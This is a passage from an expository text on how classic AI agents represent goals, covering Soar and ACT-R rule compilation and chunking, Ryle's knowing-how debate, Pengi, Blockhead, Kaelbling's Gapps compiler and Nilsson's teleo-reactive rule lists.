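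It is also debatable whether a substate is itself an explicit goal, because what Soar stores automatically is closer to a description of a problem than of an outcome. After a tie, Soar records the competing operators and the kind of impasse. It doesn't describe the state that would resolve the tie, though rules may add such a description. Newell and colleagues explain that the architecture defines when a goal terminates but not whether it has succeeded or failed. A substate terminates whether the agent applies the operator it was working on or rejects it.

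### What makes a goal explicit

ACT-R reserves a buffer for the current goal, but the buffer's contents don't have to represent a state to be brought about, as an explicit goal must. Laird explains that, with few exceptions, the fixed processes of ACT-R and Soar respond to the form of data and not to its content. The goal buffer can hold any chunk, including one that only marks which step comes next, like the arbitrary tokens that some programmers use to make one rule trigger another. The chunk in the sugar factory model does represent an explicit goal, because an output of 9 tons is a state that the factory can reach or miss, and the rules use that number to choose a workforce.

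In Altmann and Trafton's model, pending goals are chunks in ordinary declarative memory, and ACT-R has no reserved place for them. They can fade, or other goals can be retrieved instead. A pending goal is explicit in that the system can retrieve it and act on it, but retrieval depends on how active the goal is and which cues are available. A person may therefore have a goal in memory and be unable to recover it at a given moment.

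In Soar, the programmer decides how explicitly to represent a task's goal. According to Laird's introduction, Soar can store long-term goals in semantic memory, which holds general facts, and current goals in working memory. But an agent need not store its goal in either place. In the Soar manual's main example, a program stacks three blocks, with A on B and B on C. Working memory contains no description of the finished tower. A single rule detects that arrangement and halts the program. The goal does not guide the first move either, since the program may choose at random among the six available moves. If the programmer put a description of the tower in working memory, a general rule could compare it with the blocks, and the same rule would work for any other tower described there.

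The manual recommends explicit goals for many purposes but adds that some goals are difficult to represent explicitly. The 1987 paper gives the example of checkmate, which covers so many positions that a procedure for recognising them is more practical than a list. The test is then part of the rules, even in an architecture designed around goals. Two Soar programs could build the same tower by the same moves on the same architecture, one with a description of the tower in memory and the other with a halting rule.

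## Procedural and declarative knowledge, and how practice turns one into the other

In the two block-stacking programs, the description of the finished tower is declarative knowledge and the halting rule is procedural knowledge. They hold much the same information, but an agent can use the description in many ways, such as reporting it to someone, whereas the rule can only halt the program. Practice often turns declarative knowledge into rules, so a goal that once guided an agent's reasoning may no longer play any part in the behaviour that reasoning produced.

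### How facts and rules differ

Laird lists four contrasts between Soar's procedural memory and its two declarative memories, semantic and episodic. Episodic memory holds snapshots of the agent's past situations.

| | Facts and episodes | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Graphs of labelled relations | Conditions and actions |
| Access | The agent builds a cue, and the best match comes back | Conditions match working memory automatically |
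| What the agent gets | A description of a thing or an episode | The rule's actions |
| Learning | Soar records episodes automatically and stores general facts when the agent chooses to | Soar compiles reasoning into new rules and adjusts some rules after rewards |

Facts are more flexible than rules largely because they can be retrieved in more ways. A robot can retrieve what it knows about a trash can by the can's colour, brand or size, and it can retrieve a room by the fact that there is a trash can in it. A rule for dropping rubbish into a trash can takes effect only when the robot is holding rubbish next to the can, so it cannot help the robot find the nearest one.

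Taatgen and colleagues point out that facts have no effect until rules retrieve and use them. Rules can act on facts, but they cannot normally inspect other rules. Newell and colleagues explain that Soar's long-term knowledge is in its rules, which can examine only the contents of working memory. An agent with a rule for braking at red lights will brake, but it has no record of the rule to consult. To find out what it would do at a red light, it would have to imagine one and observe which action it selects.

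The agent also cannot directly inspect the numbers used to choose between rules. Laird describes a "wall" between an agent's data and the quantities the architecture maintains about those data, such as activation and utility. If ACT-R comes to favour a rule because the rule has usually led to success, the agent cannot access that history directly and can only infer something about it from its own behaviour.

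### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle's contrast between knowing how and knowing that is an earlier, philosophical version of the distinction. *Knowing how to* (Navarro, 2021) dates his main statements of it to 1945–46 and 1949. Ryle opposed the view that people act intelligently by first considering some truths and then acting on them. He argued that people can also consider truths well or badly, and that if doing this well required considering further truths first, nobody could ever "break into the circle" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*).

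Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, gives a more everyday version. Following written instructions takes skill, because the reader must know, for example, what a screwdriver is and how to use one. If every skill consisted of following instructions, the reader would need instructions for applying the instructions, and so on endlessly. People must therefore be able to exercise some skills without consulting instructions.

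Production systems stop the regress in the way this argument requires. An ACT-R model can hold instructions as facts, but it also has rules for reading and following them. The model needs no further instructions to apply these rules, because they take effect when their conditions match.

Ryle might not have welcomed the comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* stresses that he denied that intelligence requires specific internal acts, and warns that describing the dispute in terms of mental representations begs the question against him. Production rules are representations of this kind. According to the encyclopedia, his distinction between knowing how and knowing that overlaps with the one between procedural and declarative knowledge, which is a weaker claim than saying they are the same.

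The main philosophical objection came from Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who argued in 2001 that knowing how is a form of knowing that. On their account, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows that a particular way of riding is a way for them to do it, and grasps this fact in a practical manner. The philosopher Shieber rejects their conclusion and defends Ryle's argument against their criticisms.

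If Stanley and Williamson are right, a skilled cyclist and someone who has only read about cycling might know the same fact in different ways. The contrasts in Laird's list would still hold, because they concern the format of knowledge and access to it, not what counts as knowledge. But the fact that an agent acts on rules would be weaker evidence that it does not know what its actions achieve.

### The dispute in artificial intelligence

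Researchers in artificial intelligence had their own version of the argument in the early 1970s. Declarativists wanted programs to store facts and apply general reasoning methods to them, while proceduralists wanted programs to store knowledge as procedures for using it. Terry Winograd, whose language program SHRDLU relied heavily on procedures, presented the case for each side in a 1975 essay on what he called the declarative/procedural controversy.

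The case for facts was that a program can store a fact once and use it in many ways. For example, it can use the fact that a bakery closes on Mondays to answer a question about opening hours, cancel a shopping trip, or explain a locked door. A programmer who wrote procedures would have to provide for each use. The case for procedures was that much of what people know is how to do things, and that a procedure can include advice on which knowledge to apply and when. Without such advice, a general reasoning method may search through many irrelevant facts.

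Winograd thought the underlying issue was a trade-off between modularity and interaction. Facts are modular, so a programmer can add one without revising the others. Procedures let pieces of knowledge affect one another directly, which is efficient but makes the pieces harder to change separately. He and others looked for a format with both advantages. Winograd (1974) had already sketched a combined representation in lectures in Tokyo, and Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, argued that factual and procedural contents should be more closely connected.

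Production rules are a compromise of this kind. They are nearly as modular as facts, but each one specifies an action. Their weakness compared with declarative knowledge is that an agent can use a rule only in the ways its condition covers. If a rule embodies a goal, the agent cannot take the goal out and apply it elsewhere.

### When a goal in the rules is explicit

A goal may be "in the rules" without the system itself being able to find it there. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued in 1990 that information is explicit only if a system can use it without much further computation. The numeral 5 and the phrase "the fifth root of 3125" refer to the same number, but most people have to calculate before they can use the phrase. Kirsh proposed a constant-time criterion, meaning that the work needed to access the information should not grow with the size of the structure that encodes it.

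By this criterion, explicitness depends on the system as well as the symbols. Someone who has memorised the powers of five can read the phrase as quickly as the numeral. Training can therefore make information more explicit for a person without changing the page.

*Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) uses Kirsh's labels "structural" and "process" for two views of explicit information. On the structural view, information is explicit if the system contains a suitable structure for it. On the process view, explicitness depends on how readily the system can use the information. The paper proposes an intermediate position that keeps a structural requirement but treats explicitness as a matter of degree.

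An engineer can work out the four-rule thermostat's target by reading all its rules, which is easy with four rules but could be very hard with thousands. Nilsson's rule lists make this much simpler, because the goal is the condition of the top rule. But neither the thermostat nor the robot has a process that could extract the goal from its rules, so the goal is implicit for them even when an engineer can plainly see it.

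Unlike the thermostat's rules, a rule that begins "if the goal is to land a plane" would stop applying if that goal were removed from working memory.

### Evidence from people

Amnesia provides some of the best evidence that people have two kinds of knowledge. Henry Molaison, known to researchers as H.M., lost the ability to form lasting memories of new events after brain surgery in 1953. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He made fewer errors from one day to the next, although he did not remember having tried the task before.

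Neal Cohen and Larry Squire reported a similar result in 1980 with amnesic patients who practised reading mirror-reversed words. The patients improved about as quickly as people with normal memory and kept the skill for at least three months, but they were much worse at remembering the words they had read. Cohen and Squire took this as evidence that the brain treats knowing how to do something differently from knowing that something is true.

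Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer objected in 2013 that Molaison needed instructions each time. Without them he would not have known what to do with the star, so his performance still depended on knowing some facts during the session. The objection is sound, but it counts against theories in which skills need no declarative knowledge, and ACT-R is not one of them. In ACT-R, a rule that tests for the goal of tracing a star does not fire until that goal is in working memory. Practice could improve the rule even in someone who has to be reminded of the goal every day.

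A second piece of evidence is that practised skills can work better in one direction than the other. If one training session always starts two hours earlier than another, someone who knows this can calculate either time from the other. But a rule that calculates the second time from the first does not match when only the second is available. John Anderson and Jon Fincham tested this in 1994. Participants memorised examples of when people practised various sports, then used the pattern in each example to work out one time from another. After extended practice in one direction, they were slower in the reverse direction.

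One-way rules predict this asymmetry, but so does a memory of past answers, each stored with its question. The result is therefore less decisive than the amnesia studies. Participants could also still perform in the reverse direction, though more slowly, which suggests that they could use facts instead of rules.

Inability to explain a skill is a poorer test of whether it is procedural, because a person who cannot state a general rule can still rely on declarative memories of particular cases. Participants in the sugar factory experiment got better at controlling output but could not explain how it depended on the workforce. The ACT-R model of the task improves by storing facts about past days. It never represents the formula that determines output, so it could not generate an explanation of the formula either.

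### From instructions to rules

Many accounts of skill treat declarative and procedural knowledge as stages in learning the same task. *Metacognitive threshold* (Conway-Smith and West, 2023) describes a version based on work by Paul Fitts in the 1960s and Anderson in 1982. A novice retrieves instructions from declarative memory and carries them out one by one. With practice, the learner acquires task-specific rules that bypass the instructions, a change known as proceduralization. An expert has many such rules and can act quickly, with little conscious attention.

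ACT-R implements it through production compilation, which combines two rules that fire in succession into one. Taatgen and colleagues illustrate the process with a simplified air traffic control task. Participants choose a waiting plane and assign it to one of four runways, subject to restrictions on runway length, weather and type of plane. The model of a novice starts with the instructions as chunks in declarative memory and with general rules for following instructions. Two of these rules are:

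- If the goal is to do some task, and you have just done a certain step, then request the instruction for the next step.
- If the goal is to do some task, the instruction is to press a certain key, and the right hand is free, then press that key and note that you have carried out the instruction.

Suppose that the model is landing a plane and the arrow on the screen points to the right one. The request brings back an instruction to press Enter. The second rule then presses the key. ACT-R can compile the two rules as follows:

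1. It checks that the rules can operate as one. They could not if, for instance, both needed the right hand for different actions.
2. It removes the request for the instruction and the test for the instruction's arrival.
3. It fills in the details that the retrieved instruction supplied.

The result is a new rule: if the goal is to land a plane, the arrow points to the right plane, and the right hand is free, then press Enter and note that the step is complete.

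Most of the gain in speed comes from skipping the retrieval. ACT-R allows about 50 milliseconds for a rule to fire, and it calculates retrieval time as

T = Fe^(−A)

where *A* is the chunk's activation and *F* is a scaling constant. If *F* is half a second and a newly learned instruction has an activation of 0, retrieval takes 500 milliseconds. The two original rules add 100, for a total of 600. The compiled rule takes 50. Rehearsing the instruction until its activation reached 1 would cut the retrieval to 184 milliseconds, but the total would still be 284. The compiled rule also removes the risk of forgetting the instruction or retrieving the wrong one.

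In ACT-R, the new rule starts with a low utility, which rises each time the model compiles the same rule again, so it can compete with the two rules it came from only after several repetitions. The model can then compile it with other rules, until it has rules like an expert's, which press a key and shift attention to the weather display in a single step. Taatgen and colleagues report that the model closely matches how many planes people land over ten trials of ten minutes, and how long each landing takes. It matches individual keystrokes reasonably well.

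Practice can also replace a procedure with remembered facts. When people first solve problems such as D + 3 = ?, where the answer is the letter three places later, they count, and their solution times rise steadily with the number added. After enough practice the rise disappears, because they remember that the answer is G. The same model of air traffic control also retrieves past landings to guide new ones, so skill in a single task can depend on both rules and remembered facts.

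### What compilation does to a goal

The compiled rule tests for a goal because both original rules did, but its test is narrower. The original rules applied to "some task" and would have worked equally well with instructions for baking bread, whereas the new rule applies only when the goal is to land a plane.

Compiling two rules into one can remove an intermediate goal. Suppose one rule responds to the goal of leaving a room by setting the subgoal of finding the exit, and another responds to that subgoal, and to a door on the left, by turning left. Laird explains that compilation eliminates actions of the first rule that the second rule tests. Compiling these two would therefore give a rule that turns left when the goal is to leave the room and there is a door on the left. An observer might still say the agent turned left to find the exit, but the agent would no longer represent finding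 the exit as a goal at that moment. The original rules remain in memory, so the agent can still set the subgoal in situations the new rule does not cover.

Compilation can also remove the reason for a choice. In the air traffic model, one general rule looks for a past experience that resembles the current decision, and a second rule repeats the past decision if it went well. If the model recalls a successful landing of a DC10 on a short, dry runway, it can learn this rule: if you have to decide on a runway, the plane is a DC10, and the runway is dry, then choose the short runway.

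The learned rule lacks the general rule's check that the earlier landing had gone well. It also does not test the wind speed. The participants' instructions allow a DC10 on a short runway only if the runway is not icy and the wind is below 40 knots, but the learned rule would still match on a dry runway in a 50-knot wind. Bad results could lower the rule's utility over time, but the model could not detect the mistake by examining the rule.

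### Chunking in the eight puzzle

Soar's learning mechanism, chunking, produces rules, not chunks in ACT-R's sense. It compiles the reasoning that resolved an impasse, however many rules that reasoning used. Newell and colleagues trace what Soar learns from the tie among three moves in the eight puzzle, where the simulated move of tile 6 scored 1.

Soar then works backward from the score:

1. It finds the rule that produced the score. That rule compared the simulated board with the desired arrangement and found that a tile had moved into its target position.
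2. It separates the items that this rule tested into two groups. The desired arrangement existed before the simulation began, so the relevant part of it becomes a condition of the new rule. The simulated board did not, so Soar has to find out where it came from.
3. It traces the simulated board to the rule that moved the tile. That rule tested the original board, where a tile was next to the empty space. These facts also become conditions.
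4. It replaces the labels of particular objects with variables, making sure that a label that appeared twice becomes the same variable in both places.

In plain English, the resulting rule is that if you are evaluating a move in the eight puzzle, and the move would slide a tile into the empty space, and the desired arrangement has that tile there, then you give the move a score of 1.

The number 6 is missing from the learned rule because the reasoning never tested it. The reasoning depended on the tile next to the space being the one that belonged there, so the rule applies to all eight tiles and to any position on the board. The desired arrangement remains a condition because the reasoning did consult it. If the player asks for another arrangement, the same rule will compare the tiles with the new one.

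Soar also learns from the larger subgoal of choosing among the moves. The rules it learns there assign a preference to a move by comparing the current board with the desired one, without using simulated boards or numerical scores. The goal is still one of the rules' conditions.

Earlier versions of Soar made every item that any rule had tested during the subgoal into a condition, including items from simulations that did not contribute to the outcome, so the new rules were often too specific. Tracing back from the outcome removes those irrelevant conditions. Soar does not learn this way from decisions that rest on numerical preferences, because the same situation might produce a different decision next time.

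### How much Soar learns from practice

Newell and colleagues compared Soar's performance without learning, during a first attempt with learning, and when repeating the same problem. They used the eight puzzle and a task from R1, an expert system that configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. The figures for the puzzle are the number of board positions Soar examined, and the others are the number of decisions it made.

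| Task | Without learning | First attempt with learning | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight puzzle | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Computer configuration, no added guidance | 1,731 | 485 | 7 |
| Computer configuration, ten hand-written guidance rules | 150 | 90 | 7 |

The drop from 20 positions to 15 happened within a single attempt, because rules that Soar learned early in the puzzle applied later. When Soar repeated the puzzle, it chose the correct move each time and so examined only the positions on its route. Without added guidance, the configuration program learned 59 rules, which were more specific than the ten a programmer had written by hand to achieve most of the improvement.

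Practice reduces search most when the identical problem is repeated, but storing the old decisions would be enough to achieve that. A better test of generality is whether practice on one problem helps with another. After solving an eight puzzle with different starting and target arrangements, Soar examined 16 positions on the original puzzle instead of 20. The learned rules still helped when the target changed because they referred to the desired arrangement.

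The results for computer configuration were more modest. Soar worked through 15 different orders with a version of the program that already contained considerable expertise. The first round of learning reduced the number of decisions by 14 percent, almost entirely through improvements within each order. Practice on one order had little effect on the others, and some of that effect was harmful because overly general rules sent the program in the wrong direction. When Soar repeated the orders after two rounds of learning, the total reduction in decisions was 84 percent.

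Newell and colleagues found that the rules programmers had supplied were one cause of the poor transfer. Many of these rules tested for a particular number when they could have compared two quantities. The learned rules contained the same numbers, so they applied to fewer situations. Results were much more general with a different representation of the eight puzzle, in which Soar placed the tiles in a fixed order and did not test the positions of tiles it had yet to place. The learned rules did not test those positions either, and 112 rules were enough to encode 35 reusable sequences of moves.

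### When the goal drops out

Chunking preserves a goal in the new rule only if the reasoning behind that rule used the goal. In the example above, the programmer's scoring rule compared the board with a desired arrangement in working memory. The programmer could instead have written a rule that gave a score of 1 for moving tile 6 to the middle of the bottom row. In the original puzzle, both rules would give that move the same score.

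The learned rules would differ, though. With the second scoring rule, Soar would learn to favour moving tile 6 into that space without checking the desired arrangement. If the player then asked for an arrangement with tile 6 in a top corner, working memory would explicitly contain the new goal, but the learned rule would still give a score of 1 to the move that served the previous goal.

A rule can include the goal as a condition and still serve it poorly. The scoring method in the eight puzzle favours moves that immediately put a tile in place, although a solution may require moving a tile out of place for a while. Newell and colleagues note that chunking stores such flaws too. Laird describes a newer version of chunking that ensures that learned rules are correct relative to the reasoning that produced them. But if that reasoning used a poor measure of progress, the learned rules will favour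 the same poor moves, even though they check the goal each time.

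## Rule systems that pursue an end without storing it

Soar learns rules from reasoning that usually used a goal. Engineers can skip this reasoning and give an agent rules that lead to an end the agent never represents. In the 1980s, several researchers argued that agents should handle most everyday activity this way. The programs and robots they built are the strongest evidence that an agent can pursue an end reliably without storing it.

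### The complaint against planning

When Agre and Chapman wrote *What are plans for?* (1988), the usual approach to robot control was to make a complete plan, as STRIPS does, and then carry it out. They compare this to a smart planner writing a computer program and a dumb executive running it, and they raise four objections. Searching for a plan can take an impractical amount of computation, and the problem quickly gets worse as the descriptions of actions become more realistic. Other agents change the world in ways the planner can't predict. Because the executive adds nothing, the plan has to spell out every detail. Finally, a plan refers to things by names such as "block A", and the executive has to work out which object is block A. Bar codes would make that easy, but it can be hard with luggage at an airport or cars in a car park.

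Agre and Chapman argue that a robot that checks each step's preconditions, and plans again if they fail, will catch only some surprises. Suppose the robot is going to the kitchen to fetch a pen. If the kitchen door is closed, a precondition fails and the robot plans again. But if there is a pen on a desk just outside the kitchen, no precondition fails, and the robot continues a trip it no longer needs to make.

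In *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications* (1988), Kaelbling writes that a real robot's actions are often much finer-grained than a planner's operators. The robot may have to set the speed of its left wheel, whereas a planner's operator might be going through a door. The robot may also be able to move and talk at once, which planners seldom allowed for.

In *Planning Is Just a Way of Avoiding Figuring Out What to Do Next*, Brooks (1987) questioned the need for planners at any level. Something below a planner has to carry out its steps, either another planner or a program that simply does the right thing. If a program is enough at the lower level, Brooks asked, why not replace the planner above it too, and continue up the hierarchy? *Intelligence without Representation*, a history of his ideas, quotes his later clarification that a robot may have partial models of the world. He still rejected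 explicit representations of goals inside the machine.

Most of these objections apply to long, detailed plans, not to goals. Nilsson's *goto* robot, for instance, stores a destination without making a plan. The claim that an agent can also do without goals needs a working example.

### How Pengi chooses its moves

Agre and Chapman (1987) describe one such system in *Pengi*. Their program plays Pengo, a video game in which the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice cubes while bees chase it. The penguin can kill a bee by kicking an ice cube at it, and the cube slides in a straight line until something stops it. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, reports that Pengi sometimes won and played slightly better than he did, though Chapman was an expert and used subtler tactics.

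Pengi's moves come from a network of several hundred logic gates with no memory of its own. On each clock tick, the network receives signals from a visual system, sends commands to the joystick, and directs the visual system to look at something else. One group of gates may signal a proposed action, which goes ahead unless an objection from another group stands. Each proposal works much like a condition-action rule, with the visual system's signals as its condition.

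The visual system has a handful of markers, which are pointers to places on the screen. An attack on a bee uses four of them:

- Marker 0 stays on the penguin.
- Marker 1 stays on the current bee, which Pengi is either attacking or avoiding.
- Marker 2 moves around among other nearby objects. If it finds a bee closer to the penguin than the current one, marker 1 jumps to that bee.
- Marker 3 tries out nearby ice cubes as projectiles. A cube qualifies if it is stationary and there is free space between it and the bee. It doesn't qualify if the bee is heading for it and is closer to it than the penguin is, because the bee might kick it first.

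Once marker 3 is on a suitable cube, three rules apply. If the penguin isn't in line with the cube, it moves into line. If it is in line, it runs toward the cube. If it is next to the cube, it kicks the cube. The gates check all the conditions continually, so if the bee wanders out of line, the attack stops, and Pengi keeps no record that it was under way.

Pengi's best tactic is for attacking a bee that isn't in line with any cube. The penguin kicks one cube against another so that the moving cube stops in line with the bee. The penguin then walks around that cube and kicks it at the bee. A planner would represent this as four steps: go to the cube, kick it, go to its other side, kick it again. Agre and Chapman point out that the planner's executive would make the last kick because it had reached step four. Pengi makes that kick because the penguin is next to a cube with a clear path to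 the bee, and would do the same if the cube had been there all along.

The first kick is harder to explain, since it kills nothing. Pengi looks ahead to some extent. One of its visual operations starts at a cube, moves across the screen in the direction of the kick, and marks the first thing it meets, which shows where the cube would stop. But this doesn't explain why a cube there would be useful. Agre and Chapman worked that out themselves and wired the gates accordingly.

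Agre describes the method as a dynamic version of difference reduction, the strategy of the General Problem Solver. Each kick removes a difference. The first puts a cube in line with the bee, and the next removes the bee. Unlike the General Problem Solver, Pengi acts in the game itself, and its gates respond to each difference without comparing anything with a stored goal.

Agre and Chapman describe Pengi's activity as directed toward goals, including killing certain bees and winning the game. Those goals were in the minds of its designers, and nothing in the network represents a dead bee or a finished game. The closest thing to a stored goal is marker 1, which keeps Pengi engaged with the same bee from moment to moment. The marker identifies a bee, not an outcome, and it stays on that bee whether Pengi is chasing it or running away from it.

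Pengi's task was easier because its simulated visual system read object positions directly from the game, and it could always see the whole board. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, concedes that Pengi works in only one domain, doesn't improve with practice and can't cope with some kinds of new situation. Agre expected that it would need new representations if the bees changed their flight patterns substantially. Pengi is therefore good evidence that goals are dispensable in a game its designers have studied closely, but much weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

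Agre and Chapman accept that people sometimes need plans, but suggest that people use a plan much as they would use a friend's directions. Three people found their way from Agre's flat to the subway with one sentence of directions, although a street sign was missing and the sentence left out a detour around a fence. If Pengo became harder, Pengi might also need to consult a plan of this sort.

### A goal left on the table

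Chapman's other program, Blockhead, copies a stack of labelled blocks. He wrote it in a day, in reply to an objection about how large such systems would have to be. It has 152 gates and a visual system like Pengi's, and it works as follows:

1. Find the bottom block of the rightmost stack, which is the model.
2. Find another block with the same label.
3. If anything is on top of that block, move it to the table, one block at a time.
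4. Put the block on the copy.
5. Move up one block in the model and return to step 2. If there is no block there, stop.

Blockhead is as flexible as the Soar program that keeps a description of its tower in working memory, but Blockhead stores no such description. If someone gives it a different model, it builds a different tower without any change to its gates. It gets the information by looking at the model, and uses a marker to keep its place.

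The gates still determine that Blockhead copies the model rather than, for example, taking it apart. Blockhead has no separate record of what the tower should be, so it also depends on the model staying in place. If someone removed the top half of the model while Blockhead was copying the bottom half, Blockhead would find no block at the next position and stop, just as it does when the copy is complete.

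### Compiling a declared goal into rules

Wiring several hundred gates by hand is laborious, and the finished circuit doesn't show what the designer had in mind. Kaelbling's system, Gapps, lets the programmer declare the goal and leaves the wiring to a compiler. The programmer also supplies goal-reduction rules, which say how one goal can be replaced by another. There are three basic kinds of goal:

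- A goal of execution, do(*a*), is to perform the action *a* now.
- A goal of achievement, ach(*p*), is to make *p* true as soon as possible.
- A goal of maintenance, maint(*p*), is to keep *p* true for as long as possible if it is already true.

Programmers can combine these with "and", "or", "not" and "if". Not achieving *p* is the same as maintaining not-*p*. For example, a robot that must not crash has to maintain the state of not having crashed.

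One of Kaelbling's goal-reduction rules concerns being at a place. If the robot isn't facing the place, the goal reduces to facing it; otherwise, the goal reduces to having moved toward it. Suppose that further rules reduce facing a place to rotating, and moving toward it to driving forward. The compiler keeps making such replacements until only actions remain, and it collects the "if" tests along the way. For a robot that has to reach its charger, the result would be two condition-action pairs:

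- If the robot isn't facing the charger, rotate.
- If it is facing the charger, drive forward.

These rules are almost the same as the lamp-following robot's, but a program derived them from a declared goal that doesn't appear in them.

Kaelbling defines when such a program is correct by first defining when an action leads to a goal. An action leads to do(*a*) if it is *a*. It leads to maint(*p*) if, whenever *p* is true, the action ensures that *p* will still be true at the next moment. It leads to ach(*p*) if it is consistent with *p* eventually becoming true.

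Let a program consist of the pairs (c₁, a₁), …, (cₙ, aₙ). It weakly satisfies a goal G if

for every i: if cᵢ is true, then aᵢ leads to G

The program strongly satisfies G if, in addition, c₁ ∨ … ∨ cₙ is true in every situation, so that the program always has an action. Kaelbling reports a proof that the compiler's output weakly satisfies the goal given to the compiler.

Even a program with no rules weakly satisfies every goal, because it never takes a wrong step. Strong satisfaction doesn't guarantee success either. A robot that circled its charger forever could strongly satisfy the goal of reaching it, since each step is consistent with reaching the charger later. Kaelbling acknowledges that the definition may seem too weak. She saw no good way to define progress for every domain, but a programmer can use a stricter definition for a particular one.

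The compiler can also do a planner's work in advance. Kaelbling and Rosenschein, in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* (1990), give it a rule for searching backward from a goal through the effects of actions. Their example is the tower from the Soar manual, with A on B and B on C, which the agent has to finish before time 2 on a clock that starts at 0. The compiler returns five condition-action pairs, including these three:

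- If it is neither time 1 nor time 2, and all three blocks are clear, put B on C.
- If it is not time 2, B is on C, and A and B are clear, put A on B.
- If it is neither time 1 nor time 2, and the tower is finished, put A on the table.

The last rule takes the tower apart, which is correct by the definition because there is still time to put A back. The program has no action for some arrangements, because the tower can't be built from them in two moves. Marcel Schoppers had proposed a more ambitious version, the universal plan, with an action for every possible situation.

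### The hammer and the saw

Two correct programs don't always make a correct program when joined. Suppose a robot has to fetch a hammer from a room to the west and a saw from a room to the east. Its program for fetching the hammer contains the rule "if the hammer is to the west, drive west", and its program for fetching the saw contains "if the saw is to the east, drive east".

Gapps joins two programs by combining every condition-action pair in one with every pair in the other. A combined rule applies when both original conditions hold and the two actions are mergeable. Actions are normally mergeable if they don't require the same part of the robot to do different things. Driving west can be merged with saying "hello" but not with driving east, so a rule that combines driving west and driving east can never apply. When the tools are in opposite directions, the joined program has no action,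 and the circuit outputs an error signal. The program satisfies the joint goal weakly but not strongly.

Kaelbling therefore lets programmers write special rules for combinations of goals. The one for the tools works like this:

1. If the robot has the hammer, keep the hammer and get the saw.
2. If it has the saw, keep the saw and get the hammer.
3. If it has neither and the hammer is closer, get the hammer.
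4. Otherwise, get the saw.

Suppose the robot has two grippers. When it has the hammer, the program for keeping it uses one gripper, and the program for getting the saw uses the wheels and the other gripper. The compiler can join the two programs without conflict.

The robot doesn't have to remember which tool it is going for. As it drives toward the closer tool by the shortest route, its distance to the other tool can't shrink any faster, so the closer tool stays closer and the same rule keeps applying. To an onlooker, the robot would seem to have made a decision and stuck to it. But if someone carried the hammer to the far end of the building while the robot was driving toward it, the robot would turn around and go for the saw.

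Kaelbling and Rosenschein note that the joint goal can mean two things. The goal ach(hammer and saw) requires the robot to have both tools at once. The goal ach(hammer) and ach(saw) requires only that it have each tool at some time, so it could fetch the hammer, put it back and then fetch the saw. They also give a general version of the rule for any two goals, but the programmer still has to supply a test of which goal is better to pursue first. For the tools, this test compared distances.

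Another example is a robot that can push blocks and talk. Its goals, in order of priority, are to avoid crashing, to get a certain block into room 3 and to avoid bothering people. The compiler produces a program for all three goals, one for the first two and one for the first alone, and puts them in that order. The robot silently pushes the block until the block gets stuck in a corner, where the robot can't get behind it without hitting a wall. No action now serves all three goals, so the next program applies and the robot asks someone to move the block. Once they do, it goes back to pushing.

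The Gapps compiler does all the symbolic work before the robot starts, reading and rewriting explicit goals. The circuit it produces contains no goals and only outputs the action of the first true condition, even though the robot seems to have weighed its goals and given up the least important. Kaelbling and Rosenschein call a goal of this fixed kind "nothing more than a specification". They consider it somewhat superfluous to attribute such a goal to the agent, though doing so may help the designer think about the agent's strategy.

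### Rule lists that make progress

The definition of satisfaction in Gapps doesn't require progress toward the goal. Nilsson's teleo-reactive programs add this requirement through the order of the rules. As in the lamp-following robot, each action leads to a condition higher in the list, with the goal at the top. Nilsson calls this the *regression property*. Strictly, it also requires each condition to be the weakest one under which its action will have that result. A list is *universal* if it has this property and is complete, meaning it has a rule for every situation.

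His main example is a simulated robot that has to pick up a bar. It must approach along the bar's midline, an imaginary line through the centre of the bar and at right angles to it. The approach zone is a stretch of the midline from which the robot can sensibly drive toward the bar. There are six rules:

1. If holding the bar, do nothing.
2. If within reach of the bar's centre and facing the bar, grab it.
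3. If on the midline and facing the bar, move forward.
4. If on the midline, rotate.
5. If facing the approach zone, move forward.
6. Otherwise, rotate.

Suppose that another robot drags the bar aside during the approach:

| Situation | First true condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Off the midline, facing away from it | 6 | Rotate |
| Facing the approach zone | 5 | Move forward |
| On the midline, not facing the bar | 4 | Rotate |
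| On the midline, facing the bar | 3 | Move forward |
| Bar dragged aside; off its new midline | 6 | Rotate |
| Facing the new approach zone | 5 | Move forward |
| On the new midline, not facing the bar | 4 | Rotate |
| On the new midline, facing the bar | 3 | Move forward |
| Within reach, facing the bar | 2 | Grab |
| Holding the bar | 1 | Do nothing |

The robot needs no special rule to recover. It doesn't detect that anything has gone wrong, and it treats its new position like any other. It can also take advantage of luck without a special rule. If the other robot had happened to push the bar within reach, condition 2 would have become true at once, and the robot would have skipped the steps in between.

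The middle column shows the progress that a universal list guarantees. Unless something goes wrong, the number of the first true condition keeps falling until it reaches 1, the goal. With six rules, this takes at most five drops. A setback raises the number and delays the robot, but the number then starts falling again. The robot fails only if its sensors or actions keep going wrong, or if setbacks keep coming before it can finish.

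The guarantee depends on the designer being right about what each action does, and on the conditions being no stricter than necessary. Suppose rule 3 applied only when the robot was at least a metre from the bar, but the robot had to be much closer to reach it. Once the robot had moved forward to within a metre, rule 3 would stop applying, and rule 4 would rotate the robot on the spot forever.

Nilsson tested the approach on simulated robots that build structures out of bars and on a real robot that follows walls and corridors. The simulated robots stay idle while their structure is intact and start work again when something disturbs it. If another robot has done part of the job, they carry on from there. The real robot kept going despite large sensor errors and people's deliberate attempts to confuse it. Nilsson called these experiments preliminary. He also noted that because the programs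 are robust, one with mistakes often works fairly well, so the mistakes can go unnoticed until someone uses it as part of a larger program.

The top condition of such a list is the goal, and the order of the rules gives the steps toward it. Moving rule 6 to the top, where it would always apply, would make the robot do nothing but rotate, even though it would still have a rule for every stage of the job. Pengi and Gapps also give some rules priority over others, but in Nilsson's lists the order records which condition each action is supposed to bring about.

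Nilsson points out that the lists resemble the search trees of planners that work backward from a goal, so a planner could write them. If none of the conditions held in the robot's current situation, the planner could extend the search until it found one that did. The robot could then follow its rules without a stored goal for as long as one of them applied, but the planner would need the goal to write more.

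### Targets that arrive while the agent is running

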